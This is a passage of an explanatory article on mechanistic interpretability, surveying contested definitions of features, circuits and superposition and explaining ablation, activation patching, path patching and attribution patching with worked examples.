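# How settled are circuits, superposition and causal interventions in mechanistic interpretability?

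## What are circuits, superposition and causal interventions?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the computations inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses, and in most cases it is unknown.

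*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software, where you take the object apart, guess what each part does, then test the guesses. The paper distinguishes this work, which studies how a model solves a whole class of problems, from another line of interpretability research, which studies why a model made one particular decision.

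Most work in mechanistic interpretability relies on three ideas. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out a task. Superposition means that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A causal intervention changes a value inside the network to see how that affects the output.

### The parts of a transformer

Modern large language models are transformers, which predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes small models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A preceding space can change how a word is divided, so "Ralph" is a single token with a space in front of it but splits into "R" and "alph" without one.

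The transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then computes a result from this vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Each token position has one, and at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers pass their results through it.

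Two kinds of layer take turns along the stream. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. The output of a head at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which training has fixed, determine what the head picks up and in what form it adds it to the stream. Where a head looks is therefore a separate matter from what it carries over.

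In the phrase "keep in mind", the token "in" alone gives little reason to predict "mind", but an attention head can look back to "keep" and add information to the residual stream that makes "mind" more likely. The same head may also help predict "bay" in "keep at bay". But the information it adds depends only on "keep", so it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely in each case, and the model also comes to favour "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this type in single-layer models. The example is trivial, but it illustrates the kind of explanation researchers seek, in which a seemingly senseless mistake follows directly from the mechanism.

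The other kind of layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layer then adds a fixed vector for each neuron to the stream, scaled by that neuron's value. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

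After the last layer, the transformer converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the numerical value that a neuron, a head or the stream takes on a given input. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

### How the three ideas fit together

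The research programme began with image models rather than language models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They used "feature" for a single number that the network computes from its input, and claimed that such features typically track some property a person can name, such as a curve or a floppy ear. (Researchers still dispute what should count as a feature.) They defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, meaning a set of features and the weights that link them. One of their examples is a neuron that detects cars. It uses features from earlier layers to detect windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The circuit consists of the window detectors, the wheel detectors, the car detector and the weights between them.

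Olah and colleagues expected another clean car detector in the next layer, but instead found the car feature spread over a number of neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They named this superposition. To see why it can work, suppose a network has only one number in which to record both cars and dogs. It can store a car as +1 and a dog as −1. A later neuron with a ReLU recovers the cars from that number, and another recovers the dogs from its negative. Both readings fail when a photograph contains a car and a dog, because the two values add to zero, but this matters little if such photographs are rare. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data, and the networks learned this arrangement. With two dimensions available and each feature absent from 80% of the inputs, a network stored four features as two opposite pairs.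 Cammarata, who helped produce the original evidence from InceptionV1, argued in an October 2026 essay that the field, himself included, had misread it. The blogger thezvi quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*.

Observation alone can't show whether the wheel detectors in the car circuit feed the car detector, because cars have wheels and both would be active on the same photographs either way. To find out, researchers have to intervene by setting the wheel detectors to zero on photographs of cars and checking whether the car detector's activation falls. This type of causal intervention is called ablation. With language models, researchers also use activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one text into a run on another. Naseem (2026) also warns in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that a probe, a small classifier trained to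 read a property from a network's activations, can be highly accurate even if the network doesn't use that property in its later computation.

These ideas are difficult to check one at a time because each depends on the others. If superposition is common, neurons are the wrong units to analyze, because many will be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A circuit drawn between such neurons explains very little. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the link amounts to 25 connections, which nobody can consider individually. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads are polysemantic too, and networks do not divide naturally into the components of their architecture.

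The alternative is to build circuits out of directions. A direction is a mixture of neurons, or of the numbers in the residual stream, and the linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features correspond to directions. Researchers have little choice but to use directions in the residual stream because it has no preferred axes. One could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing what the model does. The stream is also crowded. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 25 MLP layers have already written to the stream, each with four neurons per dimension, so 100 neurons share every dimension. Researchers don't know the right directions in advance and have to find them, most often with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions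 from a large learned dictionary.

A polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove superposition, though. Two neurons can represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other because their directions are at right angles. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the directions of the features rather than by the behaviour of single neurons.

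Interventions are the main way to check claims about circuits and features. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a six-level scale. If a probe can read the feature from the activations, that supports a claim near the bottom. A claim near the top, that the feature helps explain what the network computes, requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. But the result is hard to interpret if the network has been divided into the wrong parts. For example, zeroing a neuron that represents both cars and dogs removes some information about each, so it is unclear which loss changed the output. A failed test is also ambiguous. Sharkey and colleagues list two remedies, dividing the network differently or revising the account of what its parts do, and the failure alone does not show which is needed.

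### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues put their programme in the form of three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

They added to the first two claims that researchers can rigorously study and understand features and circuits. This is a separate and strong claim, because a network might well contain features and circuits that are too numerous or too tangled for anyone to understand.

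They called the claims speculative and meant them partly as advice on how to look at networks. They modeled the claims on Theodor Schwann's 1839 account of the cell, which also made three. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The online journal Distill published the essay as part of a series that it presented as early-stage exploratory research.

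The third claim, universality, is less essential than the others. Olah and colleagues did not think that its failure would be fatal to the work, but it would change the work's value. If the same features appear in every model, researchers can catalogue them once, in something like a periodic table, and use the catalogue on each new model. Otherwise, researchers must pick a handful of models that matter to society, study each one separately, and hope that those models stop changing every year.

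### Four tests of an established idea

In 2020, Olah and colleagues complained that their field had no consensus on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. They compared the field to what the historian Thomas Kuhn described as a science without a paradigm. Their complaint is a good guide to when circuits, superposition and causal interventions would count as established. There are four tests, and an idea can pass one and fail another.

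The first is an agreed definition. Two researchers who look at the same network with the same facts should be able to agree on whether it contains the thing being defined. Small differences in wording can matter. Naseem describes superposition as a network representing more features than it has neurons, while *Toy Models*, by Elhage and colleagues, describes it as representing more features than dimensions. The two descriptions are equivalent in an MLP layer, where each neuron is a dimension. The residual stream has dimensions but no neurons, so Naseem's wording gives no clear answer there.

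Second, there has to be evidence that the thing exists in trained models, meaning networks trained for an ordinary task rather than to display the effect. A demonstration in a toy network shows only that something can happen, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. The test is slightly different for interventions, because anyone with access to a network can alter an activation. For these, there has to be evidence that the cause an experiment seems to reveal also operates when the network runs undisturbed, and is not a product of the intervention.

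A reliable measure gives similar results when different people apply it with reasonable care, and it ranks a correct explanation above an incorrect one. The second requirement is hard to check because nobody has the true explanation of a trained network to compare with. Researchers therefore have to test their measures on networks whose workings they already know, or trust the measures on other grounds.

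The last test is whether results generalize to other inputs, tasks and models. Size is a large part of the difficulty. The circuits that Olah and colleagues examined often had fewer than a dozen features. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers. Even GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and the largest current models have millions.

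## Do researchers agree on the definitions?

Researchers do not agree on the definitions, and many of them say so. In *Position* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues complain that "feature", "circuit" and "mechanism" can stand for different quantities in different papers, which makes results hard to compare. Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves call the notion of a feature "central yet elusive" in their review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). Some of these disagreements are only about words, but others affect experimental results.

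### Counting features

Researchers now use "feature" for a neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns, or a node in a circuit. These definitions can give different counts of, for example, how many features a network has for cats.

If features are neurons, the number of cat features in InceptionV1 depends on how strictly we count. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes one neuron per feature as the ideal case. A strict count would include only neurons that represent cats alone, which excludes InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron and might leave none. A looser count would include every neuron that responds to cats, even if it also responds to other things, and could reach dozens.

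If features are directions, as in Naseem's definition, a direction that runs across a hundred neurons may still count as one feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, allows a feature to be any geometric structure in activation space, including a curved one. One direction may not be the full representation of a concept. In the survey's example, researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other layers and in other forms that nobody has identified yet.

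The number of dictionary entries for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary. A small one might have a single entry for cats, while a larger one has separate entries for Siamese cats, Persian cats and Maine Coons. Sharkey and colleagues use this example to illustrate feature splitting, and note that researchers disagree about whether it is a problem. An autoencoder can also merge several related concepts into one entry, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). The training data affect which entries an autoencoder learns. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general pretraining text usually lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chats had one.

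These entries differ from neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Its entries did not closely track any single coordinate of the residual stream, and 100 random entries were significantly easier to interpret, on average, than 100 random neurons. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature" only for a unit of the autoencoder, which leaves open whether the unit matches a human concept. Some researchers call these units "latents" to avoid the ambiguity of "feature".

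Finally, if a feature is a node in a circuit, the count depends on the behaviour under study. A cat direction counts if later layers use it to produce that behaviour. If no later layer uses it, the count is zero, even if a probe can find the direction. Barez and colleagues similarly require a feature to be causally relevant to its concept as well as predictive of it. Joshi and colleagues instead call any subspace of a representation a feature (any line or plane through the origin, or its higher-dimensional equivalent) and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. Every space with at least two dimensions contains infinitely many such features.

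The number of features matters because superposition is a claim about how many features a network represents. When a larger dictionary replaces one entry for cats with three entries for breeds, the count rises by two even though the network hasn't changed.

### Circuits as parts and circuits as algorithms

The usual formal definition is still a subgraph, as in *Zoom In*. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) starts from a graph of the whole model, with a set of components $N$ and a set of connections $E$. A circuit is a sparse part of it:

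$$C = (N_C, E_C), \quad N_C \subseteq N, \quad E_C \subseteq E$$

A circuit is a faithful explanation of a task if the model still behaves the same way on the task's examples after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Each connection is either in the circuit or out of it. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) instead defines a "soft" circuit, which assigns a real number to every connection in the model. Two soft circuits in the same model therefore differ only in these numbers.

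Researchers also disagree about what a circuit's nodes are and how much a circuit should cover. Barez and colleagues describe two methods. In one, researchers collect a dataset of prompts that exercise an ability, such as comparing two numbers, and look for the smallest set of attention heads and MLP layers that reproduces the model's performance on it. In the other, they trace how learned features influence one another between a single prompt and the model's answer. The first method gives one circuit for a whole dataset and the second gives one for each prompt, so a circuit found with one method can't simply confirm or refute a circuit found with the other.

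Others use "circuit" to mean the algorithm that the parts carry out. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a circuit as a computational graph that people can understand, and says the aim is to learn the algorithm behind it. This requires more than finding a subgraph, because knowing which twelve attention heads reproduce a behaviour doesn't explain what any of them does.

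Whether a circuit has changed can depend on whether it is defined as a set of components or as an algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. In those studies, the circuit changed under the first definition but not the second.

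The definition can also hide multiple mechanisms. The standard workflow takes a dataset for a task and returns one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that this assumes the model has a single mechanism for the task. If the model handles some examples differently from the rest, the workflow can't reveal it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes the broader point that the circuit researchers find depends on how they draw the graph, which variables they intervene on and how they measure faithfulness.

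### What makes research "mechanistic"?

The field's name is also ambiguous. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish two technical and two cultural uses of the word "mechanistic".

In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside the network that explain at least part of the path from input to output. For example, when a model continues "ABABA" with "B", certain attention heads, called induction heads, attend to the token that came after an earlier "A". Work that only correlates activations with inputs does not qualify. Some researchers want a stricter standard, a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, induction heads are only part of an explanation. A full explanation would also cover how the model recognizes the repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict another one. Most of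 the field's early work would fail this standard, and few researchers have adopted it.

The broad technical sense of "mechanistic" covers any study of a model's activations or weights. The narrow cultural sense covers work by members of a particular community, whatever their methods, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research. Training a probe to detect cats from a model's activations is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow technical sense. It is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense only if the person who trained the probe belongs to that community.

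The cultural senses come from the field's history. Chris Olah, *Zoom In*'s first author, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to set circuit analysis apart from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier. The distinction was useful in computer vision, but in 2021 his group turned to language models, where other researchers had been analyzing network internals since at least 2016 and had run their own workshop since 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers did not engage with this community and often reinvented its methods and repeated its debates. Many popular guides to the field still begin their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022.

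A single work can use "mechanistic" in more than one sense. Barez and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, which is broad enough to include probes, but elsewhere in the survey they say that probes are not mechanistic without a causal intervention.

### Are these philosophical questions?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of the confusion concerns questions philosophers have long studied, such as what a mechanistic explanation is. Philosophers of science describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organized so that they produce some phenomenon. On this account, researchers can't work out what a part of a network does by looking only inside the network, because the part's role depends on what it contributes to the behaviour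 of the whole.

A mechanism can also be described at more than one level. A biologist may treat the firing of a brain cell as one step in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations are mechanistic, and neither is uniquely correct. Williams and colleagues therefore object to searching for a single correct way to divide a network, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as carving it "at its joints". Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

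Williams and colleagues also distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the part of the network that represents something, such as a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as cats. "Cat feature" can mean either. Finding the vehicle doesn't settle the content, because a direction that is active on photographs of cats might represent cats, or furry animals with pointed ears. Philosophers have several competing theories of what determines a representation's content, and Williams and colleagues suggest that researchers use these theories to design experiments.

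Williams and colleagues agree that some researchers do this thinking themselves, but argue that without the existing literature they are likely to reinvent it. The distinction between vehicle and content supports their case, since it removes a real ambiguity with almost no extra work. They also accept descriptions at many levels, but this helps less when two competing descriptions are at the same level. Two dictionaries for the same layer may both be useful, but if they imply different results for the same intervention, at least one is wrong about the network.

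That suggests researchers should test their choice of unit. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which proposes mathematical definitions for several of the field's terms, describes any division of a network into features as a hypothesis that experiments can falsify. Hu and colleagues make the same recommendation. When researchers find a neuron that seems to represent something, they should check whether the relevant computation is still present across the rest of the population. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, neuroscientists could still decode the details of a task after excluding the cells that were individually selective for them.

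### Loose terms in a young science

Researchers in the field concede that its foundations are weak. In their review, Sharkey and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write that satisfying formal definitions of features are elusive. They leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful. If it is merely useful, there may be better ways to divide a network than sparse autoencoders. Work based on the mathematics of causality has not yet produced an agreed set of units either. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

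Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, hope to supply the missing definitions. They argue for "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how training shapes a network, and compare it to physics, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology. The theory would examine four assumptions that interpretability researchers often leave implicit:

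- Features correspond to directions.
- Features and circuits sit in particular parts of the model.
- Each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complex computations are built from simpler modules.

Simon and colleagues want to know when each assumption holds and whether it follows from the training process and the data. They list the formal definition of features among ten open problems they expect a theory to solve within a decade.

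This is a proposal, though, and the theory's main solvable examples, deep linear networks and kernel methods, are far simpler than large language models. Simon and colleagues also accept that the theory would be too low-level to resolve questions about meaning on its own. Nobody knows how to write a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs using the pixels of a photograph. A formal definition might therefore establish that a direction is a feature, but not that the feature represents cats.

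The usual defense of loose terms is that young sciences get by with them. Sharkey and colleagues say that even confused concepts can be useful, and Simon and colleagues point out that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Neuroscience is a reasonable precedent, though it justifies starting with loose terms more than keeping them. Hu and colleagues describe how it moved from single cells that respond to faces, to patterns across many cells, to how those patterns change over time. Neuroscientists made this progress by replacing a vague question, how the brain recognizes objects, with several precise ones.

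Loose definitions matter more in some disputes than in others. The argument over "mechanistic" is mostly about wording, since relabelling a study of probes doesn't change its results. The stability of features is less simple. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can learn different individual entries while the subspaces those entries occupy stay much the same. Whether two runs find similar features therefore depends on whether a feature is defined as an entry or a subspace. Both sides can accept both measurements, but a paper that reports only one will mislead readers who have the other definition in mind.

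Other disagreements remain after everyone has defined their terms, but experiments can test them. If refusal depends on a single direction, removing that direction should make the model stop refusing harmful requests of every kind. If the model also represents refusal elsewhere, it should still refuse some. Researchers can also test the assumption that a model uses one mechanism per task. If they group the examples by how the model processes them, they may find two circuits where the standard workflow found one.

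## What does an intervention inside a network show?

Every intervention, including removing a refusal direction, follows the same basic steps. Researchers run the network on a prompt, overwrite an activation partway through, let the later layers compute from the new value, and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. The methods differ mainly in which value researchers substitute and how far they let the change spread.

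### Ablation

Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and we want to know whether an MLP layer matters for that answer. The simplest test is zero ablation, which replaces the layer's output with zeros so the layer adds nothing to the residual stream. If the score for "Rome" drops sharply, the layer was contributing something.

Zero has no special meaning for an activation, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). If a neuron's value always lies between 4 and 6, and small variations within that range carry its information, setting it to zero removes that information but also removes a steady contribution of about 5 that was present throughout training. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the neuron's value with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda call this only slightly more principled than zero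 ablation, and the average may still be a value that the neuron never takes.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input, such as "The Louvre is in", so the network does produce the new value on at least one input. It also makes a more specific change. Activations on the Colosseum prompt carry several pieces of information, including that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zero ablation can remove all of these at once, while resampling from the Louvre prompt changes only the landmark.

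### Activation patching

Activation patching uses a pair of prompts in the same way, usually in the opposite direction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, take "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The experiment has three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
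2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the value from the clean run.

If the third run's output shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", the replaced activation carried information about the landmark that later layers could use. Researchers then repeat the third run for each component they want to test, such as each attention head.

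The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several prompts to compare with the Colosseum prompt. An Italian version of the sentence helps locate where the model represents the language, and "The Louvre is in" helps locate where it handles the landmark. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" isolates the part that selects which fact to recall. The experiment can't detect components that play the same role in both prompts. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country.

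To measure the shift, researchers often use the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda normalize it so that results from different prompts are comparable:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean run, −1.0 on the corrupted run and 2.0 on the patched run. The score is

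$$\frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{3.0}{4.0} = 0.75$$

so the patch restored three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean result completely. Scores can fall outside this range. A patched logit difference of −2.0 would give −0.25, meaning that the patch pushed the model further toward "Rome".

If several components form a chain, restoring any one of them might bring back most of the answer, and their scores would add up to more than 1. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the component contributes three quarters of the answer. The score also rises whether the patch makes "Paris" more likely or "Rome" less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model can score well, because the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer and the damage weakens that preference. They recommend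 checking the two logits separately.

### Why the direction of a patch matters

Researchers can also patch corrupted values into a clean run, which is the same operation as resample ablation. This often identifies different components than patching clean values into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a circuit of three components, in which A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one. If C is an AND gate, it is 1 only when A and B are both 1, whereas an OR gate needs at least one of them to be 1.

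| Circuit | Component patched | Clean value into corrupted run | Corrupted value into clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A or B alone | No change | Breaks the behaviour |
| AND | C | Restores the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour |
| OR | A or B alone | Restores the behaviour | No change |
| OR | C | Restores the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour |

With the AND gate, putting the clean value of A into the corrupted run leaves B at 0, so C stays at 0 and A appears irrelevant. Putting the corrupted value of A into the clean run turns C off, which reveals A's role. The OR gate reverses this. The clean value of A turns C on in the corrupted run, but the corrupted value leaves C on in the clean run because B is still 1.

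In transformers, an attention head that depends on an earlier one can behave like part of an AND gate, and redundant heads can behave like an OR gate. Some backup heads become active only after researchers disrupt the main head, an effect called self-repair.

A patch that doesn't change the output is therefore weak evidence that a component is uninvolved. *PatchLens* (2026) says that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That would be wrong for the AND circuit, where A carries the information but needs B as well. A figure caption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* also associates OR circuits with patching corrupted values into a clean run, the direction in which A and B have no visible effect.

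Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching clean values into a corrupted run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and that patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. A neuron's clean value can be sufficient in this sense even if the neuron needs other components to produce it. In another of their examples, a made-up model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". If we corrupt both words and restore only the neuron, the model predicts "Prize" again, although the head still copies the wrong word. This happens because the neuron's restored value comes from the clean run, where the head copied "Nobel".

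### Path patching

Ordinary patching lets a change spread to every later component, which makes it difficult to tell whether one component affects another directly. Component A might influence the output only through B, or act on the output directly while B reads from A and adjusts the strength of the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these two arrangements look identical in an ordinary patching experiment.

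Path patching separates them by controlling which connections can carry the change. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) does this with a sending head and one or more receivers, which can be other heads or the final state of the residual stream. Researchers run the original prompt with the sender's activation taken from another prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values, and record what the receivers would compute. Then they run the original prompt again, overwrite only the receivers with the recorded values, and measure the change in the logit difference.

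Freezing the other heads stops them from passing the change along, so if A's effect on the output disappears, that effect must have travelled through another head. The procedure does not freeze the MLP layers, though, so a "direct" effect may still pass through them.

The direction of the patch matters for paths too. In the Nobel example, restoring the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron in the corrupted run brings back the answer. If we instead corrupt as much of a clean run as we can without breaking the answer, we have to leave three paths clean, those two and the one from the head to the neuron. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) proposes path patching as a formal way to state claims about where a model carries out a behaviour.

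### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every pair of prompts. This is manageable for the attention heads of a small model, but *AtP* (2024) notes that a state-of-the-art model may have billions of parts to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The backward pass is the calculation that training uses to find how the output responds to small changes inside the network.

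Let $a$ be a component's activation, $\delta$ the change that the patch would make and $M$ the metric. The exact effect and its estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

where $\nabla_a M$ is the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as the activation starts to move away from $a$. The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at this rate all the way to $a+\delta$.

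This estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the metric is the output of a single ReLU whose input is −1 before the patch and 3 after it. The patch raises the output from 0 to 3, so its true effect is 3. But a small change to the input at −1 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0 and so is the estimate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces such errors to curvature, meaning that the gradient changes between the unpatched and patched values.

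The errors are large in real models as well. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact scores for the connections in a model and found a weak relationship, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. On average, the estimates were about twice the exact scores. In one case the paper examined closely, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial gradient overestimated the effect.

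A common remedy, called integrated gradients, is to average the gradient at several points between the two inputs. In the ReLU example, we could divide the distance from −1 to 3 into four equal steps. The gradients at the midpoints of these steps are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average, 0.75, multiplied by the distance of 4 gives the correct effect of 3. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses this midpoint version to study how steering changes refusal.

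Another remedy is to run exact patches where the estimate is least reliable. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on test prompts in GPT-2. A component's error on one set of prompts also strongly predicted its error on another, so researchers can identify the components with large errors in advance. Attribution patching therefore works best for finding candidates, before running exact patches on the ones that matter.

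### Advice from 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda found that each patching paper tended to use its own metric and its own way of corrupting prompts, so they repeated several earlier experiments with different choices.

Zhang and Nanda mainly compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the vectors for the key tokens, and the other swaps those tokens for similar ones, such as one landmark for another. Earlier work on factual recall had used noise and found the effect concentrated in the early-to-middle MLP layers. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak largely disappeared when they swapped tokens. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They didn't conclude that the earlier result was an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak.

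Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the mechanism they were trying to study. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", a model should answer "Mary", and GPT-2 small has a few attention heads that copy the name. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 58% of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Zhang and Nanda then restored an earlier group of heads that normally controls where the copying heads attend. This recovered the whole effect when tokens had been swapped (a normalized score of 1.04), but only about half of it when noise had been added (0.49). Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative, but recommended swapping tokens wherever possible.

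They also recommended measuring the logit difference rather than probability, because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. In one of their tests, the corrupted model gave the right name an average probability of only 3%, so a harmful patch could lower it by at most three percentage points. One head that worked against the right answer lowered it by 2.2 points. This was below their detection threshold, but the head showed up clearly in the logit difference.

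A year later, Heimersheim and Nanda gave another reason to measure effects in logits rather than probabilities. Raising a logit by 2 can increase a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Logits are closer to how a transformer works, since each component adds its contribution to the residual stream. They still advised computing several metrics, because agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one alone. They also suggested intervening on whole layers before smaller parts. For prompts, they recommended closely matched ones to explore and a wide range to confirm a hypothesis.

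Much of this advice has lasted. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda reported that researchers had largely stopped using noise. *PatchLens* describes the same three runs with one landmark swapped for another, and says that researchers normally test many layers, positions and prompt pairs rather than report a single patch. Researchers now regularly use gradient estimates, with corrections for their known errors.

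Researchers vary more in the metrics they use. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) separately adds up the probabilities of words that fit an idiom's figurative meaning and those that fit its literal meaning, and classes a component as necessary for a meaning if a patch lowers that meaning's total. Adding probabilities is understandable when many words would be acceptable, but the total can't fall below zero, so a harmful effect is hard to see when the starting probability is low.

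### What the evidence allows researchers to claim

*Unboxing the Black Box* divides the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Joshi and colleagues use a finer scale, the three-rung "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't by itself justify a claim on a higher one.

The bottom rung is association. Suppose a probe reads the sentiment of a text from layer 12 with 92% accuracy. The information is available there, but Naseem warns that the model may not use it. Joshi and colleagues cite a real case in which probes read parts of speech from BERT, an earlier language model, with more than 97% accuracy. When other researchers removed the information such probes relied on, BERT's language modelling barely changed.

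Suppose a model is given the prompt "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to", and patching attention head 9.6 with its activation from a prompt with the names swapped moves the answer from "John" toward "Mary". This shows that intervening on the head changes the model's answers under the conditions tested, but not that the head is the only mechanism for the task, because other routes might have the same effect.

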